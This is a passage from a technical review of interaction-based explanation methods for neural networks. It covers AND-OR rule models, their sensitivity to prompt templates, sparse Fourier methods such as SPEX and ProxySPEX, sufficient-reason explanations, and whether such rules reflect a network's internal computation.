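The strongest part of the study is an intervention because, unlike the correlations, it shows that the analysis led to something useful. Wang and colleagues added a penalty on long rules to the training objective. In most settings, the penalty improved both overlap with reference answers and ratings from GPT-5, including on three benchmarks that weren't used for training. Too large a penalty made the student models worse.

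But it doesn't show that long rules were the problem, because the penalty also affects shorter ones. To save computation, the method randomly splits the words into two or three groups and treats each group as one variable. A 13-word input can have only two groups, since each needs at least five words. Because of exact matching, a group's effect is the sum of the effects of all the rules within it, including single-word rules. The penalty therefore discourages large changes in the score when about half the words appear, whichever rules cause them. A useful control would penalise short rules, or changes in the score under random masking, and check whether the students improve just as much.

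### Sensitivity to prompts

Small changes to a prompt's format can change a model's answer. In August 2026, Qin and colleagues measured how much they change the rules. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions from two standard benchmarks, ARC and MMLU, using five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. For each pair of templates, they compared every rule that was salient under at least one of them:

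$$d_S = \frac{|\tilde I_S - \tilde I'_S|}{\left(|\tilde I_S| + |\tilde I'_S|\right)/2}$$

Here Ĩ and Ĩ′ are the rule's effects under the two templates, rescaled so that the strongest effect under each template has size 1. The value of d is 0 if the effect doesn't change, 0.67 if it doubles, and 2, the maximum, if it changes sign, whether from +1 to −1 or from +0.1 to −0.01. A model's sensitivity is the average of d over rules, template pairs and questions.

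Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. These are surprisingly high. Two unrelated lists of rules, with signs matching half the time, would have a score of 1.5 if each salient rule were three times weaker in the other list, and 1.8 if each were ten times weaker.

When the answer changed between templates, about half of the salient rules changed sign, as expected if the signs were random. Only 2.7% to 6.8% kept the same sign and roughly the same size. Most of the rules were also unstable when the answer stayed the same, which Qin and colleagues describe as hidden instability that output tests can't detect.

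Some of the instability may come from the search for a mixture of AND and OR rules, which can produce a different list of rules after a small change in the scores. Repeating the analysis with AND rules alone would test this. Another test would be to add small random errors to one template's scores and measure how much the rules change.

The comparisons between models are more convincing, since all the models went through the same procedure. Sensitivity was lower in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, and it fell as model size increased. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them, even when the number of active parameters was similar. Putting worked examples in the prompt also lowered sensitivity, and the first example usually had the largest effect. The ranking of models hardly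 changed when the researchers varied the salience threshold from 0.05 to 0.20, and the main findings also held for open-ended tasks and paraphrased prompts.

In each case, the improvement was largest for short rules, while long rules remained unstable. Qin and colleagues infer that complex patterns are hard to stabilize in models. A simpler explanation is that long rules magnify small shifts in score that a new template causes.

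Models with higher sensitivity scores gave less consistent answers, as one would hope, but this also means that sensitivity partly duplicates answer consistency, which takes much less computation to measure. A researcher can also detect changes that don't alter the answer by comparing the log odds of the correct option under two templates, which takes two runs of the model instead of thousands. The rules would add more if sensitivity measured on four of the templates predicted which questions the model gets wrong on the fifth better than those log odds do.

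## Extending the method to long inputs

Most of the studies described so far explain about ten input variables, because each added variable doubles the number of network runs. If a run takes 40 milliseconds, the 1,024 runs for ten variables take 41 seconds, but twenty variables take 12 hours and thirty take 16 months. A 500-word page has more than 10^150 masked states.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* acknowledges that the computation grows exponentially with the number of input variables, n, and suggests using phrases or sentences as variables, or explaining only a few important words. Grouping words lowers n but hides the separate effects within each group. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the review "Her acting never fails to impress". In their sentiment classifier, "never" and "fails" each have a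 strong negative effect, while the pair has a strong positive one. If these effects were −1, −1 and +3, merging the two words would show only their total of +1. Reducing a 500-word page to ten variables would require groups of 50 words each.

### Noise in long rules

Long rules are also hard to measure, because the AND formula magnifies small errors in the scores. It computes a k-word effect by adding and subtracting 2^k scores. If the errors in those scores are independent, their variances add, so the error in the effect has 2^k times the variance of the error in a single score and 2^(k/2) times its standard deviation.

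| Words in the rule | Scores combined | Typical error if each score is off by about 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10 |

A network normally gives the same input the same score every time, so "noise" here mostly means rounding and the many tiny dependencies that a short list of rules leaves out. A researcher working with ten variables can allow for some of this noise by accepting a small error in the fit. But when there are hundreds of variables, an algorithm has to find the rules from a tiny sample of imperfect scores, and the amplified noise can make the search fail.

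### The sparse Möbius transform

Kang and colleagues developed a way to compute the AND formula, or Möbius transform, without running the network on every masked state. They assume that only K of the 2^n effects are non-zero and that these K rules are scattered at random among the possible sets. In a second version, they also assume that each rule has at most t words.

The algorithm selects a small, structured set of masked states and applies the AND formula to their scores. Each resulting number is the sum of the effects of all the rules in one "bin". With enough bins, many contain only one rule.

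To find which words such a rule contains, the algorithm repeats the measurement with one word always masked. If the bin's value drops to zero, the rule contains that word. Testing words one at a time takes n repetitions, but short rules need far fewer because the algorithm can mask many words together. This is group testing, which Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 to screen soldiers for syphilis by pooling their blood samples.

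After identifying a rule, the algorithm subtracts its effect from the bins in other selections of masked states. This may leave another rule alone in its bin, so the process continues.

The number of runs grows roughly in proportion to Kn, or to Kt log n if the rules are short. For a six-word review simplified to four rules, the method needed 56 of the 64 masked states, so it saved few runs. For artificial functions with 1,000 variables and 100 rules, it recovered every rule from roughly 100,000 runs, or 10^−294 per cent of the masked states.

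Those functions had exactly 100 rules in random places, as the theory assumes. The tests on real models used only about 20 variables, few enough to compute every effect for comparison. For a breast cancer classifier and two language models, a near-perfect fit required up to a few thousand AND effects. That is a small share of the roughly one million possible effects, but far more than the 50 or so strong rules that researchers report for ten-word inputs. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the shorter lists often include OR rules and always leave out weak ones, but a list of a few thousand rules would still be much too long to read.

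In 2025, the same five researchers and two colleagues reported that the algorithm fails in practice because the AND formula amplifies noise. They switched to a different way of writing the scores.

### The Fourier representation

The Fourier transform used here also assigns a number to every set of words:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S), \qquad v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

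The coefficient F(T) measures how the score depends on whether an even or an odd number of the words in T are present. It averages all the scores, with some signs reversed, so independent errors largely cancel. With ten words, the typical error in a coefficient is 1/32 of the error in a single score, compared with 32 times for the ten-word AND effect.

Parity is an awkward idea for a reader, but a researcher can convert the coefficients into AND effects:

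$$I^{\text{and}}_{S} = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T)$$

Take the film review that scores 0 when "boring" and "disappointing" are both masked and −2 otherwise.

| Set | Fourier coefficient | AND effect |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1.5 | 0 (the constant) |
| {boring} | 0.5 | −2(0.5 + 0.5) = −2 |
| {disappointing} | 0.5 | −2(0.5 + 0.5) = −2 |
| {boring, disappointing} | 0.5 | 4 × 0.5 = +2 |

The conversion gives the same AND effects as before, with the same noise, because the full set of coefficients contains the same information as the scores. Dropping small coefficients before converting reduces the noise. With ten words, the AND effect of a pair depends on 256 coefficients, and its typical error is twice that of a single score. If only five of those coefficients are really non-zero and the researcher drops the rest, the error falls to 0.28 times that of a single score. Long rules remain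 a problem because the formula multiplies any error in the coefficient for a ten-word set by 1,024.

Long AND rules are also hard to find in this representation. An AND rule over k words turns into 2^k coefficients, each 2^k times smaller than the rule's effect. A three-word rule with an effect of 3 becomes eight coefficients of size 0.375, which an algorithm can detect. A ten-word rule becomes 1,024 coefficients, each about a thousandth of the rule's effect, which could easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

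### SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use this representation in *SPEX* to explain inputs of up to about 2,000 words. They assume that a small number of Fourier coefficients, mostly for sets of fewer than five words, account for most of the variation in the score. The score is the raw output for the positive class if the model is a classifier, or a measure of how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the masked text if it writes answers.

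SPEX also sorts coefficients into bins, in three arrangements of 256 bins each. To identify the coefficient in a bin, it reruns the network after switching a chosen group of words, masking those that were present and restoring those that were masked. The switch reverses a coefficient's sign if the group includes an odd number of the coefficient's words. Repeating this with different groups gives a string of plus and minus signs that identifies the coefficient's set of words.

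Smaller coefficients in the same bin can flip some of the signs. Kang and colleagues therefore take the patterns from an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications, so that a standard decoder can recover the right set despite a few wrong signs. SPEX then subtracts that set's coefficient from the other bins and repeats the process.

At the main setting, SPEX uses 21,504 runs for inputs with 12 to 36 variables and 43,008 for those with 974 to 1,992. For inputs with 14 or fewer variables, this is more than testing every masked state, since 14 variables have only 16,384. For long inputs, it is a tiny fraction of the total, since 974 variables have 2^974 masked states.

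Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 random masks per input. They tested DistilBERT, a small classifier, on film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. DROP's questions require counting or arithmetic, and HotpotQA's require facts from several articles. The last column shows the best result for a method that gives each variable a single weight.

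| Dataset | Input variables | SPEX | One weight per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

For long inputs, this tests prediction, unlike the R² of 0.997 for ten-variable AND-OR models, because almost none of the test masks were used to fit SPEX. The table also includes a comparison with word weights alone, which the AND-OR studies lack. On short reviews, word weights alone reach 0.84, so interactions add relatively little to the fit. They add much more on short HotpotQA inputs.

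The fit for long inputs is mediocre. With an R² of 0.71, the typical error is 54% of the scores' standard deviation, about ten times the figure for the ten-variable models. For the longest DROP passages, SPEX is only slightly better than word weights. But the explanations are short. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX found an average of 82 non-zero coefficients.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and pulling the lever might strain the reader, who hasn't stretched. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave the correct answer, not to pull the lever, in only 11.8% of trials. SPEX found that many words in the sentence about stretching counted against the correct answer. When the researchers deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives an extra reason not to pull the lever. I find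 this more convincing than a good fit to the model's outputs, because the explanation suggested a surprising change that the researchers could test.

### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs still take a lot of computation for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by first training a faster model to predict the network's scores. They run the network on randomly chosen masks and fit gradient-boosted trees to the resulting scores. These are a large collection of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. An exact procedure then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients. Butler and colleagues find that keeping about 200 coefficients is enough to preserve the fit, and they sometimes adjust those they keep by regression on the original scores.

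The method works best if the interactions are hierarchical, meaning that the subsets of a set with a large coefficient usually have large coefficients too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 inputs from each of two tasks. When they removed one word from a set with a large coefficient, the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest over 80% of the time on average. AND and OR rules both produce this pattern because each gives equally large coefficients to every non-empty subset of its words. The result is therefore consistent with networks behaving as if they use such rules, but other functions can be hierarchical too.

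Decision trees suit hierarchical functions because they choose one word at a time. If the score depends only on the parity of five words, no single word helps to predict it, so the tree has no basis for choosing its first split. In simulations with ten five-word parity terms and none for their subsets, the trees performed poorly.

The tests covered reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 words and patches. The number of runs was between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n, or about 7,000 to 28,000 for a 400-word text. On 1,000 test masks per input, ProxySPEX fitted about 15% to 25% better than a model with one weight per variable. It matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs, but was only about three times faster for the small review classifier and five times faster for the image model, because fitting the trees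 also takes time.

### A successor from 2026

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also fits trees but skips the Fourier step. Each leaf of a decision tree applies when certain words are present and certain others are masked, so it converts directly into AND rules. For example, a leaf that adds −1 when "never" is present and "fails" is masked gives AND effects of −1 for {never} and +1 for {never, fails}. This conversion stays fast for deep trees, whereas the time the Fourier conversion takes can grow exponentially with depth.

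ProxySHAP can also correct for the trees' mistakes by estimating interactions in the difference between the network's scores and the trees' predictions. For Shapley interactions among k ≥ 2 words in an input of n words, the variance of this correction can grow in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. With 1,000 words and three-word interactions, the number of runs would have to be well above a million to keep the variance small. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 variables.

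Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP's reported errors are lower than ProxySPEX's, and its uncorrected version works with more than 1,000 variables. In many of the tests on tabular data, the model being explained was itself made of trees, which may favour ProxySHAP, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on language and image models. The errors are for Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, which average a group's joint effect over many selections of the other words. An AND effect uses only states in which all the other words are masked, so its error could be much larger.

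### OR rules at this scale

Butler and colleagues also derive a formula for OR effects:

$$I^{\text{or}}_{S} = -(-2)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} (-1)^{|T|}\, F(T)$$

The formula follows from swapping "present" and "masked" as usual, which reverses the sign of every coefficient for an odd number of words. In the film review, it gives −4 × 0.5 = −2 for the pair and 2(−0.5 + 0.5) = 0 for each word, as before.

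But this formula produces only OR rules, just as the earlier one produces only AND rules. SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP don't search for a short mixture of the two. *Reconciling Contradictory Views* cites the sparse Möbius transform, SPEX and ProxySPEX as ways to make interaction-based explanations practical for long inputs, but these methods solve only part of the problem for AND-OR models.

It should be possible to compute a mixture of AND and OR rules. If a fitted model has 200 Fourier coefficients for sets of at most five words, those sets have at most 6,200 non-empty subsets in total. A researcher could allow an AND rule and an OR rule for each subset, then minimise the sum of absolute effects while reproducing the fitted model exactly. This is a manageable linear program, although it would have the same ties between lists of rules as the ten-word version.

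### What random masks can miss

Exact matching covers every masked state, but a long text has too many to check. If each of 1,000 words has a 50% chance of being masked, about 99.8% of the masks keep between 450 and 550 words. A high R² on such masks shows that the explanation works for texts with about half their words masked, but the sample will almost certainly not include the intact text.

The method can also miss rules that rarely apply. A rule that requires 20 particular words applies in about one random mask in a million, so 43,008 runs would probably never trigger it. But it always applies to the intact text, where it could have a large effect.

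Kang and colleagues partly address this by masking the few words that SPEX identifies as most influential and measuring how much the output changes. On long inputs, masking these words changed the output more than masking the words chosen by methods that give each word a single weight. This shows that SPEX finds words that matter in a nearly intact text, but it doesn't show that SPEX correctly predicts the score after masking.

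The AND and OR effects derived from these models have a similar weakness because they are extrapolations. The half-masked texts used to fit the models include almost none of the heavily masked inputs that determine short AND rules, or the nearly intact ones that determine short OR rules. However, finding the right sets takes more computation than measuring their effects. Once an algorithm proposes a set, a researcher can calculate its AND effect directly and compare it with the derived value. This takes four runs of the network for a pair of words and 32 for a set of five.

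## Whether the rules are the network's own logic

Quanshi Zhang's group often presents the rules as more than a summary of the network's outputs. They argue that because a short list of rules reproduces the network's scores on every masked state, "we can regard AND and OR interactions as primitive inference patterns" of the network. They also cite rules that recur across inputs and models.

Lou and colleagues require a primitive pattern to explain the score accurately, make sense to a reader, and belong to a short list. They argue that AND-OR rules meet all three requirements, but none concerns what happens inside the network.

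An early theorem by Ren and colleagues has the same gap. It states that a graph of AND rules "faithfully encodes the inference logic of the DNN", but the equation that follows shows only that the rules and the network give equal scores on all masked states. If that's all "encodes the logic" means, the theorem is correct, but it would still be correct if the network's scores were replaced with die rolls.

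The best argument that the network computes something like these rules is that it would otherwise be a strange coincidence for 100 of them to reproduce 1,024 scores. However, Zhang and colleagues' own theory offers another explanation. Few rules suffice when the average score rises smoothly as more words appear and the effects don't cancel much. Their proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture, and they expect similar patterns in other kinds of black-box system. If the shape of the scores is why few rules suffice, then few will suffice however the network produces those scores.

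Zhang and colleagues make a much weaker claim in their discussion. They call the rules an "analytical lens" and concede that the rules are only a projection of the network's real patterns and not fully equivalent to its function. One reason is that the rules cover so few inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^47 ways to fill ten positions in a prompt, and the rules describe 1,024 of them.

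The claim and the concession conflict if "primitive inference patterns" means the steps that the network takes, but not if it means a useful way to describe outputs. Li and Zhang were similarly cautious in 2023, when they found that rules were sparse and recurred but wrote that it was "still hard to say" that the rules were an essential explanation of the network.

One of their experiments does suggest that rules reflect what a network has learned. They trained three image classifiers to tell birds from background, first on normal photographs and then on versions with blue birds and red backgrounds, where colour alone solves the task. As expected, rules that combine several image patches made up a smaller share of the total strength in networks trained on the coloured images. This is good evidence that the rules can reveal when networks have learned different strategies, although it doesn't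 show where in the network those strategies are.

### A sum of rules is not a logical formula

Even as a description of outputs, an AND-OR model isn't a logical formula for the decision. Suppose that a, b and c are 1 when three particular words are present and 0 when they are masked. The score is

$$a + b + c - 1.5$$

and a positive score means "yes". One word gives −0.5 and two give 0.5, so the answer is "yes" when at least two words are present:

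$$(a \text{ AND } b) \text{ OR } (a \text{ AND } c) \text{ OR } (b \text{ AND } c)$$

The AND-OR model has a constant of −1.5 and three single-word rules, each with an effect of 1. It contains no conjunction, although the output is "yes" only when at least two of the words are present.

The constant determines how many of the three words the network needs for "yes". If it were −0.5, any one word would be enough, and if it were −2.5, the network would need all three. The list of rules is the same in all three cases, so a reader who sees only the rules can't tell whether the decision is an AND, an OR or a majority vote.

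A researcher could instead explain the decision itself, scoring "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. With AND rules only, each pair has an effect of 1 and the set of all three words has an effect of −2. The pairs now match the formula, but the −2 doesn't correspond to anything in it. The −2 is needed because all three pair rules apply when every word is present, and their effects add up to 3 instead of 1.

A related complaint is that Ren and colleagues' explanation is only a linear model, such as a bag of words. They reply that a deep network triggers different rules on different inputs, whereas a bag of words uses the same features every time. This is a fair reply about the network as a whole, but within one input the explanation still adds up effects, and the logic of the decision depends on how the total compares with zero.

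### Sufficient reasons

Other researchers produce explanations that are logical in a stricter sense. A sufficient reason, also known as an abductive explanation, is a set of input parts whose values guarantee the network's decision, whatever the other parts are. In the majority example with all three words present, {a, b} is a sufficient reason for "yes", and so are {a, c} and {b, c}. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that one input can have several such explanations for the same prediction.

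Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, illustrate the guarantee with a small network that has three inputs. When the inputs are 0, 1 and 1, the score is 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. If the second and third inputs stay fixed and the first takes any value from 0 to 1, the score for class 1 lies between 15 and 22, and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 always scores higher, so the second and third inputs are a sufficient reason for the prediction.

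To find a sufficient reason, a program starts with every input part fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For each part, a solver searches for values of the freed parts that would change the decision. If none exist, the part stays free. Otherwise, the program fixes it again and keeps it in the explanation. The result is minimal, meaning that the program can't drop any single part, but it may not be the smallest possible. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features form a minimal explanation, although a third feature would be enough by itself.

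They also warn that two features can each be irrelevant alone but critical together. An OR rule records this kind of redundancy. In the film review that scores 0.4 with both words masked and −1.6 with only one present, either "boring" or "disappointing" guarantees a negative score whether or not the other is masked, so a program can free either word but not both.

Proving the guarantee takes a lot of computation. Each check is an NP-complete problem, so its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and the number of checks grows with the number of inputs. Researchers therefore usually let the free parts change only slightly. Boumazouza and colleagues limit the change in each pixel to 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. They compare their method, FAME, with VERIX+, an earlier method that uses an exact solver.

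| Network | Pixels fixed, VERIX+ | Seconds | Pixels fixed, FAME | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 | 225 | 9 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 | 122 | 6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 | 333 | 5 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 | 322 | 7 |

FAME is faster because it calculates cautious bounds on the network's output instead of searching exactly. Its explanations still guarantee the decision, but they may include some unnecessary pixels. They are also long. The shortest average in the table is about 16% of a digit image's 784 pixels, and the guarantee covers only tiny changes. The largest network that Boumazouza and colleagues explain is a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which is much smaller than a language model.

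The guarantee also covers only the winning class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that it doesn't describe how confident the model is across the inputs an explanation covers. In the majority example, {a, b} guarantees "yes", but the score is 0.5 without the third word and 1.5 with it. If these scores are log odds, the probabilities are 62% and 82%. Unlike a sufficient reason, an AND-OR model gives both numbers.

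A sufficient reason must guarantee the output whatever the other parts of the input are, which may be too strict to be useful for text. The other words in a film review could include "not" or "I disagree with people who think that", so a sufficient reason would often have to include most of the review.

A weaker guarantee can be checked without running the network again. A researcher who already has the 1,024 scores for ten words can call a set of words sufficient against masking if every masked state that keeps those words leads to the same decision. For a set of three words, this means checking 128 scores. It would be useful to include this check in published explanations, since readers otherwise have to work out from the effects whether a set of words is enough to determine the decision. The check should use the network's own scores, not a shortened list of rules.

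### Queries with AND and NOT

Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024) start from the same AND effects but take a different approach in *Towards Symbolic XAI* (explainable AI). A user writes a logical query, and the method adds up the effects of the sets that satisfy it. For the query "easy AND NOT take", those are the sets that contain "easy" but not "take". The table applies this to the invented "take it easy" scores from the section on computing effects, leaving out the constant.

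| Query | Sets with non-zero effects | Total |
|---|---|---|
| take AND easy | {take, easy}, {take, it, easy} | 3.5 |
| easy AND NOT take | {easy} | 1 |
| take AND NOT easy | {take} | 0.5 |
| NOT take | {easy} | 1 |

The first three rows show that "take" and "easy" matter much more together than apart. The last row is the score with "take" masked, minus the constant. Schnake and colleagues also describe versions that divide each effect among several queries, as Shapley values divide it among words.

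They argue that this improves on AND-OR rules because AND and OR can't express every logical relationship, whereas AND and NOT can. For example, no combination of AND and OR means "'bad' without 'not'". This criticism of AND-OR models is only partly right, because the models add up effects that can be negative and so can represent the same pattern with an effect of −1 for {bad} and +1 for {not, bad}. A query is easier to read, though, because it combines rules that a reader would otherwise have to add up.

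Schnake and colleagues also search for the query that best describes a prediction. They score each query by how closely the sets that satisfy it correlate with the sets that have large effects. They tried this on a BERT sentiment classifier with 36 sentences of the form "A but B", whose halves have opposite sentiments. For "Strange it is, but delightfully so", the best query was "delightfully AND NOT strange it is". Across the sentences, 83.9% of the best queries included words from the second half and 93.5% excluded words from the first.

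The NOT in these queries means that "delightfully" raises the score mostly through sets that don't include "strange it is". It doesn't mean that the classifier checks whether that phrase is absent, since the sentence contains it.

Because the first half of the sentence seemed to hardly matter, the researchers predicted that the classifier would do about as well without it. On 410 sentences, accuracy was 84.63% with the whole sentence and 84.39% with only the second half. This is more convincing than a good fit, because the researchers used the explanation to predict results on shortened sentences. It still doesn't show how the classifier ignores the first half.

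A query total is exact if the effects are exact, but it doesn't guarantee a decision. To keep the automatic search manageable, Schnake and colleagues calculate effects only for sets of at most four parts and limit text queries to groups of consecutive words joined by at most two ANDs.

One version of their method does use the network's internal computation. It traces the score back through the layers along paths that link words, and adds up the relevance of all the paths that pass through exactly the words in a set. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have different totals. The totals also depend on how the researcher divides relevance at each layer, so they aren't a direct reading of the network's logic either.

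### Different circuits with the same rules

Two networks with the same scores get the same rules, however they work inside. Here is a small example with the words "boring" and "disappointing", where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is masked. Each network has one hidden unit, which outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{Network A:} \quad & -2 + 2\max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2) \\ \text{Network B:} \quad & -2x_1 - 2x_2 + 2\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1) \end{aligned}$$

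| Words present | Hidden unit in A | Hidden unit in B | Score of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| both | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Networks A and B both produce the film-review scores, which can be explained by one OR rule or by three AND rules (−2 for each word and +2 for the pair). The unit in A is active only when both words are missing, while the unit in B is active only when both are present and corrects for double counting. The AND rules happen to match the parts of network B, but they are equally exact for network A, which has no such parts.

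A researcher who can change the networks can tell them apart by fixing the hidden unit's output at zero. Network A then scores −2 on every masked state, while network B scores −4 when both words are present.

In a related result, Ren and colleagues explained trained networks with different numbers of layers and found that a deeper network with more parameters didn't always have a more complicated graph of rules. This makes sense if the rules describe the function that a network has learned, because a deep network can compute a simple function. A short list of rules therefore doesn't imply that the computation inside the network is simple.

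Butler and colleagues sensibly claim only that their explanations answer "what combinations of inputs matter?" They leave the question of how the model computes its answer to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts, but see the first question as a useful step towards the second.

Mechanistic researchers look for a circuit that produces a behaviour and test it by changing the network. The circuit is necessary if disabling it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they disable everything else. In language models with up to a billion parameters, *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) finds small subsets of the parameters that are both necessary and sufficient for a very basic behaviour, predicting the next token from the current one alone.

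*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) searches 18 models for the smallest set of components that still gives the same prediction when everything else at the same position in the text is set to zero. For Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, two components, about three parts in a million of the model, were enough. Random sets of the same size never reproduced a prediction. The search finds no sufficient set for some predictions, and the two components may still use a lot of computation from other positions. But the method identifies particular parts of the network, which AND-OR rules can't do.

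Evidence about circuits also has weaknesses. Setting most of a network to zero puts the rest in a state that never occurred in training, much as masking most of a prompt does. The strictest tests cover only narrow tasks. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short program on every input in a chosen domain, and whether each connection is necessary. It explicitly doesn't try to verify whole language models.

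### Do rules transfer better than neurons?

Zhang and colleagues' reply is that the whole network encodes each rule, and that rules transfer between inputs and models while individual neurons don't.

Rules recur across models more often than chance would explain, but models with similar outputs will share anything calculated from those outputs. Shapley values and the score itself would also transfer, but that would not make the score a more fundamental part of the network than its neurons. Networks A and B above share every rule even though their hidden units are never active at the same time, so in their case perfect transfer of rules does not show whether the networks work alike.

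We should also expect neurons not to match by position, because shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. Li and Zhang acknowledged in 2023 that researchers can't directly align the inner features of different networks. This is a measurement problem and doesn't show that the networks have nothing in common inside.

A fair comparison of rules and neurons would match the neurons first. A researcher could train two networks from different random starting points, pair their neurons by how similarly they respond to one set of inputs, and then measure how well the pairs agree on new inputs. The test should also include groups of neurons, since a network may spread one feature across many of them. The published comparisons by Zhang and colleagues measure how often rules transfer but don't include a matching test for neurons.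 Even if rules transferred better than matched neurons, this would show that the networks' behavior is more similar than their internal computations, as we'd expect of two networks trained on the same task.

Lou and colleagues are more careful on this point. They write that the mechanisms behind the agreement between language models "remain open".

### Linking a rule to a component

There would be much stronger evidence that a rule is part of the network's own logic if disabling a particular component removed that rule and left the others unchanged. A straightforward test is to run the network on all the masked states, disable a component, run it on the same states again, and compare the rules' effects.

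Suppose that disabling either of two components lowers the score for "take it easy" from 6 to 3.

| | Intact score | Effect of {easy} | Effect of {take, it, easy} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network as trained | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| First component disabled | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second component disabled | 3 | −2 | 3 |

An ordinary test on the intact sentence would make the two components look equally important. The rules show that the first affects the score only when the whole phrase is present, while the second affects it whenever "easy" is present. AND-OR rules could therefore be useful to mechanistic researchers, even if the rules aren't mechanisms.

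The researcher can also treat the component as an extra input variable. The effect of {take, it, easy, component} is then the phrase's effect with the component working, minus its effect with the component disabled. The difference is 3 − 0 = 3 for the first component and 3 − 3 = 0 for the second. The researcher should use only AND rules, because their effects are unique.

Such an experiment would need controls. Disabling random components of the same size would show how much the rules change when any such component is lost. Replacing a component's activity with its average instead of zero would disturb the network less. The researcher should also choose the component using some sentences and test it on others that contain the same phrase. Finally, if the component carries the information that the phrase is complete, copying its activity from the intact sentence into a run with "easy" masked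 should restore much of the missing effect.

None of the studies of AND-OR models described so far includes this test. The closest experiment is by Butler and colleagues, who used the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the components that move information between positions in a text, as the variables. They switched off different combinations of heads while the model answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers. Taking interactions into account also let them remove more heads than they could with a method that gives each head a single weight. This experiment intervenes on the inside of a language model, but its rules involve only heads. An explanation that included both words and heads would connect the two.

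The layer-by-layer comparison by Cheng and colleagues shows at which layer the information behind a rule becomes readable. But a layer can contain information that the rest of the network never uses, so the comparison doesn't replace tests that disable a component.

If the test found a few components that each remove one rule across many sentences, that would be strong evidence that networks contain something like these rules. If every component changed every rule a little, Zhang and colleagues could reply that they expect this, since they hold that the whole network encodes each rule. But then the claim that rules are primitive patterns would make no prediction about the inside of the network and would be hard to distinguish from the claim that the rules describe its outputs well.
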